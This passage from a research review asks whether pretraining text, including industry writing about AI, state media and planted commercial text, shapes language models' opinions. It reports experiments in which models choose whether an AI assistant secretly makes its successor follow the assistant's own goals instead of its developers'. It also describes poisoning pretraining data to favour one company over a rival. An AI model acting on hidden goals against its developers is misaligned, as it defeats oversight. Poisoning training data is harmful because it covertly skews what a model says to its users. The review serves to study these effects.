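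Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not establish a cause. Establishing one requires experiments that change the training text, such as those Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

None of the eight policies concerns AI. The closest is liberal economic policy, which the team defined as free markets, deregulation, privatization and competition. In Dolma, 2,134 documents opposed it and 681 supported it. If web writers treated AI companies like other businesses, the corpus would push a model towards favouring their regulation, contrary to the suspicion about industry writing. However, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), which examined 15 political topics in C4, found a clear progressive lean on social topics such as abortion and gender equality, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. The two studies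 used different corpora and methods, and neither is a safe basis for guessing the balance on AI.

### Weaker and different links

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more questions and found a weaker link. They searched five corpora for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and had a Llama model score how far each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight post-trained models for their views, 30 times per case.

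Two versions of an early Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Another model, BLOOMZ, showed no significant correlation with the available corpora, perhaps because it was also trained on many other languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed corpus, and at 0.48 with Democratic voters in a survey. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show whether the model resembles the corpus or the voters more.

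GPT-4o and Google's Gemma also correlated significantly with Dolma, though OpenAI and Google have not disclosed what those models trained on. A match with a corpus is therefore poor evidence that the corpus caused a model's views, since the match may reflect what the web as a whole contains. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between Olmo's views and its post-training data, but that data had relevant documents for at most 15 of the 32 cases.

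Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a different conclusion about where opinions come from. They gave seven base models and their post-trained versions invented disputes between countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which side was more justified. They describe six of the seven base models as nearly neutral towards China. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to even in English, although it was trained mainly on Chinese text. The post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

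This is good evidence against the simplest version of the corpus account, in which Chinese text automatically produces a pro-Chinese model. But "nearly neutral" covers a wide range of results. The base model least favourable to China put about twice as much weight on the other country, on average. At odds of 2 to 1, a program that always chose the most likely answer would pick the other country every time.

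Bladon and Bent also say that base models may hold leanings that a forced choice does not bring out. Under the mixture formula, this could happen if a base model learned from equal amounts of pro-China and anti-China writing and so looked neutral on average. Post-training could then shift the weight towards one of the two opinions, both of which the model had learned from the corpus.

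## Experiments that add or remove training text

Researchers can test whether the correlation that Ceron and colleagues found is causal by training otherwise identical models on different text and asking them the same questions. Two recent papers did this with state-controlled news and text about how AI systems behave, which are both close to industry writing about AI.

### Tracing state media into a corpus

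Waight and colleagues asked whether governments that control their news media influence chatbots they neither own nor regulate. They began with China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. The team had 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to these scripts and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved news and political teaching.

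They searched for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that draws on Common Crawl and has 189 million Chinese documents. Their program compared every run of five words in two documents and gave the pair a similarity score from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To test this cut-off, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them, the other in 95%.

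About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

The paper compares the 1.64% of documents counted as state media with the 0.04% from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which makes state media about 41 times as common. However, the two counts use different methods. A document counted as state media if it shared passages with a state article, wherever it appeared, but counted as Wikipedia only if it came from Wikipedia's own web address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text the same way it had searched for state media text, the ratio fell to 12.

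Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and most of the rest shared only some passages with a state article. A count by website, like the ones researchers have made for C4, would have missed nearly all of this text. Such a count could also miss nearly all the text from press releases about AI.

The corpora of commercial models are secret, so the team tested what these models had memorized. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state media and gave each model the first half of each phrase. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost word for word. They did this at least as often as with phrases typical of other Chinese web text, so they had probably trained on state media too.

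### Training a model on scripted news

To find out what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. (Parameters are a model's weights.) They continued its pretraining with one of three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
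- random web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with little or no overlap with the state articles

Each version of the model trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and the team saved a copy after every 6,400. All the copies then received the same fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. The researchers asked them, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o should choose each copy's answers about half the time.

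After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model won almost 80% of comparisons. Those examples totaled at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. However, a slightly more favorable answer counts as a win just as a complete reversal does. Some answers did reverse. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on all 64,000 scripted examples answered that China is a democracy.

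The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. But the scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar subjects, so the way they were written must matter as well as their topic.

The effect would probably be weaker in a commercial model. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. Llama 2's training data also had little other Chinese text to balance it. The effect shrank when the team translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. It also appeared in the newer Llama 3.1, so it isn't unique to Llama 2.

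### Signs of the same effect in commercial chatbots

The effect was strongest when the team asked questions in Chinese, weaker in Japanese, which shares some characters with Chinese, and weaker still in English. If state media has influenced commercial chatbots, those chatbots should therefore describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, a prediction the team could test.

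Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, asked once in Chinese and once in English. The team translated the answers so that nobody could tell which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, but only 52.8% of the time when it was about other countries, which is no different from chance. GPT-3.5 was therefore not more flattering in Chinese across all countries.

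When language models did the judging, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions from real users.

Finally, the team looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably four commercial models tended to portray its government in the national language relative to English. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the Chinese results.

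Other explanations remain possible for the commercial models. People may praise their own government without being told what to say, and developers may fine-tune their models differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of a commercial chatbot's slant comes from state media.

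The result can occur without anyone intending it. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments or that the governments control their media with chatbots in mind.

### Applying the method to industry text

Waight and colleagues write that their argument applies to any large institution, such as a company, that can make a lot of text easily available. Each of their six studies has a possible counterpart for industry writing about AI.

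| State-media study | Possible study of industry text |
|---|---|
| Search a corpus for passages from state articles | Search a recent corpus for passages from AI companies' press releases and blogs |
| Test whether commercial models have memorized typical phrases | Do the same with phrases typical of company announcements |
| Continue pretraining on scripted news, other news or web pages | Use company posts, independent reporting on the same events, or web pages |
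| Ask the same question in Chinese and English | Ask the same question in marketing language and plain language |
| Repeat with real users' questions | Use real questions about AI |
| Compare countries by press freedom | Compare languages by the share of AI writing that comes from companies |

The fourth counterpart is the least certain. Marketing English and plain English share nearly all their tokens, whereas Chinese and English use mostly different ones, so any difference between the answers would probably be smaller than between Chinese and English.

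There are other reasons to expect a weaker effect from industry text. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a critical mass of text, phrase their main ideas consistently, and write in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. AI companies may meet the first two conditions, since phrases such as "AI-powered" appear on many pages. They don't meet the third in English, the most common language in training data. Unlike the Chinese state, they also can't censor their critics.

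The conditions might apply better to a smaller language, if translated company announcements make up much of its text about AI. In a short additional study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence models, and that this influence is again stronger in languages confined to one country.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues changed what models read about AI itself. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. The models differed only in their training text:

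- The first had ordinary text.
- The second had text without most discussion of AI. The team removed the 9.30% of web text that their blocklist flagged and filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The third had ordinary text plus documents about AI systems behaving badly.
- The fourth had ordinary text plus documents about AI systems behaving well.

Language models wrote the added documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it did, and why it rejected the alternative.

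The team then gave the models 4,174 questions that put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the assistant's own.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. The added documents covered the situations in those questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

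| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

Removing AI text and adding positive documents each improved the answers to both sets of questions. Adding negative documents worsened the answers to the article questions by only six points and had no effect on the textbook questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that adding stories about bad AI makes a model behave worse, and better evidence that the AI text already in the corpus does.

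The model trained on ordinary AI text made the bad choice 45% of the time, slightly less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests that ordinary AI text leaves a model with mixed predictions about what an AI would do, and it doesn't show a strong tendency to behave badly.

These results are for base models. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with positive documents.

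The model trained with negative documents ended up better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. But when they added negative documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training. The order of the text seems to matter as well as its content, and a count of negative pages would not have predicted either result.

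### How far the AI-text results can be trusted

Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA chip, so the team trained each only once. Their error bars show how much the answers varied with the wording and order of the options, not how much they would vary if the team repeated the training. The drop from 45% to 9% is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance differences between training runs, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be.

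The positive documents also closely resembled the test. A model trained on 2,800 accounts of an AI making the right choice in a situation may just be recognising that situation when tested. The textbook questions reduce this concern but don't remove it, because they cover the same kinds of risk.

Tice and colleagues also tested more general positive portrayals of AI by adding 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. This worked much less well than adding documents about specific high-stakes choices. They suggest this may be because most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or because models of this size can't apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to serious decisions. Product pages that praise AI have at least as little to do with such decisions, so they may do little to change how a model acts.

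Removing almost all text about AI may also leave a model with too little information about what people expect of an AI assistant. This is probably why the model trained without AI text often gave answers closer to random on personality tests. Some of its improvement on the main test might come from treating "AI assistant" as another helpful character.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up the experiment with AI agents in mind.

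### A model's conduct and its opinions

None of these questions were about whether AI is good for the economy or whether governments should regulate it. A model could refuse to deceive its developers and still argue against every proposed AI law, so the good or bad choices don't measure opinions for or against the industry.

*Social Priors* (2026) reports that documents describing the people who use AI changed how much models trusted and cooperated with others, while documents about misbehaving AI produced a different pattern. Text about AI companies' products might have yet another effect, which is a reason to consider each kind of text separately.

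In this experiment, ordinary AI text taught models that AI assistants are untrustworthy. This still complicates the suspicion of a pro-AI tilt, since one might expect the opposite result if industry promotion dominated what models learn about AI. But the blocklist was better at catching warnings about AI than cheerful advertisements for it, so much of the promotional text may have stayed in both versions of the training data.

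The web text also predates 2023, so the experiment covers neither the promotion nor the criticism that followed ChatGPT.

### Companies, politics and animals

The nearest thing to an experiment on industry text used companies outside the AI industry. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders could deliberately influence a model through its training text. They pretrained small models on web text containing small amounts of writing that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna, or Citroën and Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

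In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens raised this preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. Much smaller amounts also had a clear effect. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, only 2.6 points of the 19-point increase remained, less than 15% of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40%.

The experiment by Graf and colleagues is good evidence that a small amount of one-sided commercial text can change a base model's preferences. Its implications for AI companies are less clear. The experiment used the same 40 short texts repeatedly, while industry writing is varied and competes with other writing on the same subject. A preference between two car makers is also simpler than a view on regulation.

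Real political writing has produced smaller changes. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes further pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media. Left-leaning text generally moved them to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but most of the changes were small. Text from after January 2017, when Donald Trump first took office, moved models further from the political centre than earlier text did. A similar comparison of writing about AI from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could show whether its effect on models has changed.

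Text can also change a model's values without arguing for them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents, many in the form of institutional reports. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent organizations naturally consider and linked it to efficiency and innovation, but included no instruction to care about animals. Company writing often presents AI adoption in much the same way, as ordinary good management.

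The model scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison is uneven, because the first model was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples; the company preferences did not last either.

### The missing experiment

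No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without the technology industry's writing about AI and then compared the opinions in its output. Existing work suggests how to run such an experiment.

The corpus would need to include recent crawls. Researchers would first find the text about AI, then separate the industry's writing from the rest. They could start with company websites and use the text matching that Waight and colleagues used to find copies of press releases elsewhere. Blogs by technology workers should have their own label, because quality filters keep far more blog text than corporate news. The researchers could then train five versions of the model.

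| Version | Change to the corpus | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Baseline |
| B | Remove industry text about AI | Measure its total effect |
| C | Remove the same amount of other text about AI | Check whether any loss of AI text has this effect |
| D | Replace industry text with independent writing on the same subjects | Separate the industry's slant from its choice of subjects |
| E | Double the industry text | Check whether more text has more effect |

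In versions B and C, unrelated text would replace the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. In version E, the extra industry text would replace unrelated text. All five models would then get the same post-training, and the researchers would question them before and after it.

The questions should cover benefits, regulation and risk separately, for example whether AI will do more good than harm in schools, whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful models, and how likely AI is to cause a disaster. An average across them could hide opposite changes, since a company may promote its products and warn about their dangers on the same website. Questions about an unrelated subject, such as nuclear power, would serve the same purpose as Waight and colleagues' questions about other countries. Factual questions about AI would show whether a model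 had lost knowledge along with opinions.

The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of removing text. In the earlier invented example, removing all the vendor text would leave only policy reporting. Favourable answers would then fall from 68% to 40% (28 points) for the prompt in marketing language, but only from 48% to 40% (8 points) for the one in plain language.

By the standard formula, the researchers would need about 600 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 48% to 40%. They would need hundreds of different questions, because repeated answers to one question would all depend on the model's response to that wording. They would also need to train each version several times to distinguish the effect of the text from chance differences between runs. Three runs of each version would take about 300,000 H100 hours, based on the compute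 that Tice and colleagues report.

Smaller models would cost much less to train. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes running several pretraining experiments at once on a single model with about 1 billion parameters, with little effect on its training overall. One model can't be trained both with and without the industry's writing, but researchers could choose which subjects to remove. They could remove industry text about AI in medicine from one model's training data and industry text about AI in education from another's, then compare the two models' answers on both subjects.

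Continuing the pretraining of an existing model would take even less compute. This can test the effect of adding text but not of removing it, and it probably exaggerates the effect on a base model because the new text comes last. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a helpful design, though for post-training. It mixes the opinions of two groups in eleven proportions, from 0% to 100%, and tests three base models. Mixing company posts and critical writing in the same proportions would show whether a model's view of AI changes gradually or flips at some point.

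Tice and colleagues have released their models, so a first test would need no new training. Anyone could ask the models about AI's benefits, regulation and risks to see whether training on text about how AI behaves also changes their answers about AI policy.

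## What training after pretraining changes

Chatbot users get answers from a post-trained model. If those answers favour AI, the cause could be the web text used in pretraining or something the developer did later. The example answers in the fine-tuning data may favour AI. The judges that compare answers, often language models themselves, may rate optimistic ones higher. Or the model may describe AI favourably because it has learned to answer as an AI assistant.

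The habit of speaking as a chatbot by default seems to come from post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, at several points in its training. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model could play a chatbot in a story but did not speak as one by default. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens changed that. If a bias in the model's output depends on this role, counting web pages in the pretraining data will not reveal it.

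### Asking the same question after each stage

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training. Researchers can ask each checkpoint the same question and see when the answer changes. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models suit this method because both have checkpoints after fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, and the institute has published much of the post-training data.

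The hard part is questioning the base model, which completes text and may not answer at all. A difference between the base model and the fine-tuned one may only mean that the model has learned to answer questions. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, set out each question in a "Q:" and "A:" format.
- Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, added the word "Response:" after the question.
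- Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, gave base models the start of a sentence and measured the probability of each possible ending.

These methods don't always work. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which tests how easily suggestions sway a model, leaves the OLMo 2 base model out of one comparison because the model stopped answering with a letter. Ceron and colleagues found no statistically significant stance in the Olmo 3 base model on two of their eight policies.

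Even with perfect measurements, comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows when a lean appears, but not everything that could have caused it. If both favour AI, the fine-tuning data might still have produced the same lean in a neutral base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a stronger design. It fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own example answers and on the other's, using three random seeds. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality".

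The patterns of cognitive bias depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. This is good evidence that later training does not erase the effects of pretraining. But the two base models differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the result does not isolate the effect of the corpus. Cognitive biases also differ from opinions about AI.

### Naming a brand and recommending one

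Parikh's study of brands is the stage-by-stage work closest to the question of industry influence. He asked 102 models about 42 product categories, from soda to cloud providers. In separate conversations, he asked each model to name a brand, choose one or recommend one. In another conversation, he asked for a recommendation and then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

| Question | Categories where the models' most common brand differed from the one they named | Answers matching the brand the same model usually named |
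|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

Models mostly named market leaders, but when they had to pick one brand, they tended to switch to the same alternatives. They picked Brooks over Nike for running shoes, Firefox over Chrome, DuckDuckGo over Google, and Signal over WhatsApp. How often each brand appears in a corpus might predict which one a model names, but it would be a poor guide to which one the model recommends.

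Training on text from technology forums could explain why the models came to choose Firefox, Signal and DuckDuckGo over better-known names. It explains less well why they also came to choose Aldi, Hermès and Sierra Nevada beer.

In the AI assistant category, Anthropic's models recommended Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. Companies train on much of the same public web, so the amount of praise for Claude online probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Post-training that teaches a model its name and maker is a more likely cause. However, Parikh did not test this, and each company also has pretraining text that others lack.

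Models did not favour their makers' other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. The preference for Claude therefore seems to be about the model's identity, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's models favour AI in general.

Giving a model web access may not change its recommendations. In a small check, Claude Opus 5.5 could search before answering but did not in any of the 42 categories. It moved away from the market leader in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models had also moved away from it.

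### When the recommended brand takes over

To find out where these preferences come from, Parikh tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. (The last number is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

The base models already connected certain brands with advice. After "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", Tulu's base model continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. In 16 categories, the 102 models recommended a different brand from the one they named. Each base model gave the recommended brand a larger share after advice wording than after fame wording in at least 7 of these categories (10 for one model), and a smaller share in at most one. The mixture formula would predict this, since sentences giving advice and sentences about fame resemble different web pages.

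Parikh then gave every checkpoint the same lists of three brands and asked which one it would pick. He started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability of each brand coming next. He also reversed each list, because base models favour whichever brand comes first. In 26 categories, the brand that the 102 models picked differs from the one they named. The percentages below are the chance of choosing the picked brand over the named one, averaged over those categories.

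| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | Change during preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

Fine-tuning made little difference, preference optimization made a large one, and reinforcement learning then left the result about where it was.

The preference data contains almost nothing about these brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers from Olmo 3's data for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The preferred answer named the brand the model later picked first in only three cases, and the market leader first in five. The models can't have learned so many preferences from so few direct examples, although the data could contain indirect associations that the search missed.

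The change also affected choices that didn't involve brands. When Parikh asked Olmo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% in the base model, 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimization. The probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

Parikh suspects that the models pick up general preferences from the language models that judge answers, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the Tulu base model's favourite, preference optimization moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). However, Parikh used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that had rated the answers. A similar test on the Olmo models found no clear movement towards the brands recommended by Qwen 3 32B, which had written many of the preferred answers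 used to train them.

Which stage matters is also less certain than the table suggests. When Parikh had Olmo 3 7B generate its picks instead of measuring probabilities, the picks changed during reinforcement learning, not preference optimization. Olmo 3.1 32B's direct recommendations had already changed during fine-tuning. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. But the figure for a fourth model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, also rose from 58% to 79% between its base and final versions, so the overall shift after pretraining is well supported.

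### How judges change the odds

The mathematics of preference optimization helps explain how an association from pretraining can combine with a judge's taste. An equation that Bhatia and colleagues give for DPO can be rearranged as:

probability after = probability before × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ a constant

The reward measures how strongly the judges favour an answer. β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier version, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. This describes the ideal end point of training, which real training only approximates.

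When there are only two possible answers, the equation multiplies the odds of one against the other by a fixed factor. As a made-up example, the judges' preferences might triple the odds of a favourable answer about AI, or cut them to a third.

| Favourable answers before | If judges are indifferent | If judges triple the odds | If judges cut the odds to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 73% | 24% |
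| 55% | 55% | 79% | 29% |
| 68% | 68% | 86% | 41% |

A chatbot that answers favourably 73% of the time could have learned from a corpus that is 73% favourable and had judges with no preference for optimism. It could equally have learned from a slightly unfavourable corpus and had judges who like optimism. Comparing the corpus with the chatbot's answers therefore doesn't settle where the lean came from, and the corpus may have had an influence even if the two differ. The 48% and 68% models still differ after the same preference training.

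Even if the judges have no view on AI, they might prefer confident or ambitious answers, and the brand results suggest that this preference could spread to subjects the preference data hardly mentions.

### Opinions, habits and wording

In other studies, fine-tuning plays a bigger role. Bhatia and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at different stages of post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

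The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a ChatGPT model, raised the probability that a small Llama model would answer neutrally on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of that increase in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration after training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. In the samples the team classified, 72.3% of WildChat's examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

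Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a chatbot's balanced or enthusiastic answer about AI could be a side effect of the examples its developer chose.

Ordinary preference data barely changed the models' stances, because the better and worse answers usually took the same side and differed mainly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs that took opposite sides, DPO had a much larger effect. This seems to conflict with Parikh's result, in which preference data that mentioned almost no brands changed brand choices. The studies used different preference data, which may explain the difference. A choice between running shoes may also be easier to shift than a stance on immigration, but neither study tested these explanations.

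Parikh found a different pattern for other simple choices. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), he asked for one-word answers to 96 prompts and compared them with the most common answers among 105 models. Olmo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer 23% of the time as a base model and 54% after fine-tuning, and later training stages changed that rate little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer the prompts at all.

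Vo and colleagues offer a way to separate lasting preferences from effects of wording. They wrote 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and asked each one 30 times. They counted a preference when one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. They then put the same request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and calculated:

depth = share of direct replies giving the top answer × share of reworded replies giving it

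A preference with a depth above 0.40 counted as deep, and the rest counted as shallow.

| Olmo 3 7B | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% of requests | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Final model | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training mostly added preferences that disappear when the wording changes. Among the fine-tuned model's deepest preferences, 62.3% matched the base model's top answer, compared with 20.7% of the shallowest. If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, an attitude that persists across many wordings probably began in pretraining, while one that appears with only a single wording more likely came from later training. However, this evidence comes from preferences about subjects like butterflies, which are very different from AI regulation.

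Studies of social bias and sycophancy also find that much of the behaviour appears during pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints and found that social biases emerge very early in pretraining and remain mostly stable afterwards. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that base models already responded more to some kinds of suggestion than to others. Post-training made these differences several times larger in OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, but not in Llama 3.1 models.

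Evidence from inside a commercial model is rare. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that most of the safety-related properties it examined in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The paper warns against assuming the same of other companies' models.

Post-training can also make a model less like the public. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with the responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. A gap between a chatbot's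 answers about AI and opinion polls could therefore arise after pretraining, even if the corpus matched public opinion.

### Where models learn to recommend AI

*Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript under review, addresses this question directly, but no public copy appears to exist as of early December 2026. Trabelsi and colleagues cite it as tracing the origins of AI recommendations but don't report which stage of training it identifies.

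They do report one of its findings, that models recommend AI more often when a question contains superlatives or refers to the present. All 100 of their own requests for advice were worded this way, as in "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", so AI might appear in fewer than 75% of the lists if the questions were plainer. The wording could matter because it resembles web articles about investment trends, or because post-training taught the models to treat such questions as requests for something exciting.

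No published study appears to have asked the same model about AI's benefits, regulation and risks after each stage of training. Tice and colleagues questioned models before and after post-training and found that some effects of the pretraining text persisted, but they asked about how an AI should act.

Researchers could run a first study at little expense using the public Olmo 3 checkpoints. They could turn the requests for advice into sentence openings, such as "The most promising sector to invest in now is", and measure the probability of an AI-related ending at each stage. They could compare these with plainer openings, such as "One sector that people invest in is", and test many rewordings of each.

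If the base model already favoured AI when giving advice, researchers could search its public corpus for similar passages. If the preference appeared only after preference optimization, they could check whether the better answers in the training pairs favoured AI or were merely more upbeat. Giving several base models the same post-training, as Itzhak and colleagues did, would help show how much the preference depends on pretraining.

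## Answers on AI's benefits, regulation and risk compared with the corpus account

Under the mixture formula, a model's answer depends on which documents the question resembles. People write about AI's benefits, its regulation and its dangers in different places and for different reasons. A model trained on a single corpus could therefore give enthusiastic answers about AI's benefits and fearful ones about its dangers.

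### Three predictions

| Subject | Example question | Text the question resembles | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Which career should I choose? | Product pages, company blogs, developer forums, investment advice | Favourable to AI |
| Regulation | Should governments regulate AI more? | News, legal commentary, policy essays | Mixed, leaning towards regulation |
| Catastrophic risk | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | AI safety writing, science fiction | Alarmed |

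The prediction about regulation has the weakest support. It relies on cautious North American news coverage and on Ceron and colleagues' finding that political documents in Dolma mostly oppose free-market economic policy. Nobody appears to have counted the views on AI regulation expressed in a corpus.

If post-training or the role of AI assistant made a model speak well of AI on every subject, the model should recommend AI careers, oppose new AI laws and give a low estimate of the risk of disaster. Answers that combine enthusiasm with alarm would therefore favour the corpus account, but only modestly, because a person can reasonably expect both great benefits and serious danger from AI, and a developer could train a model to say so.

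### Careers, investments and start-ups

The 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested put AI in 75% of their top-five lists, but the share varied greatly by subject. Each subject had 25 questions.

| Subject | Lists that include AI | Average position when included |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |

Some of this variation comes from the questions. Ten of the investment questions are about asset classes or portfolio strategies, where one would expect answers such as bonds or index funds. If AI appeared in none of those lists, it appeared in about 69% of the other investment lists. Ten of the start-up questions ask for software ideas, where an item such as "AI-powered customer support" would count as a mention of AI.

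The set-up also made the models look more decided than they may be. The team asked for exactly five items, without explanations or caveats, and set the temperature to 0, which can make a slight preference look like a firm one. The superlatives in the questions probably encouraged the models to recommend AI.

Promotional text could produce these lists, but so could an accurate picture of an economy in which AI is growing fast. The lists can't show which explanation is right, because there is no correct list to compare them with.

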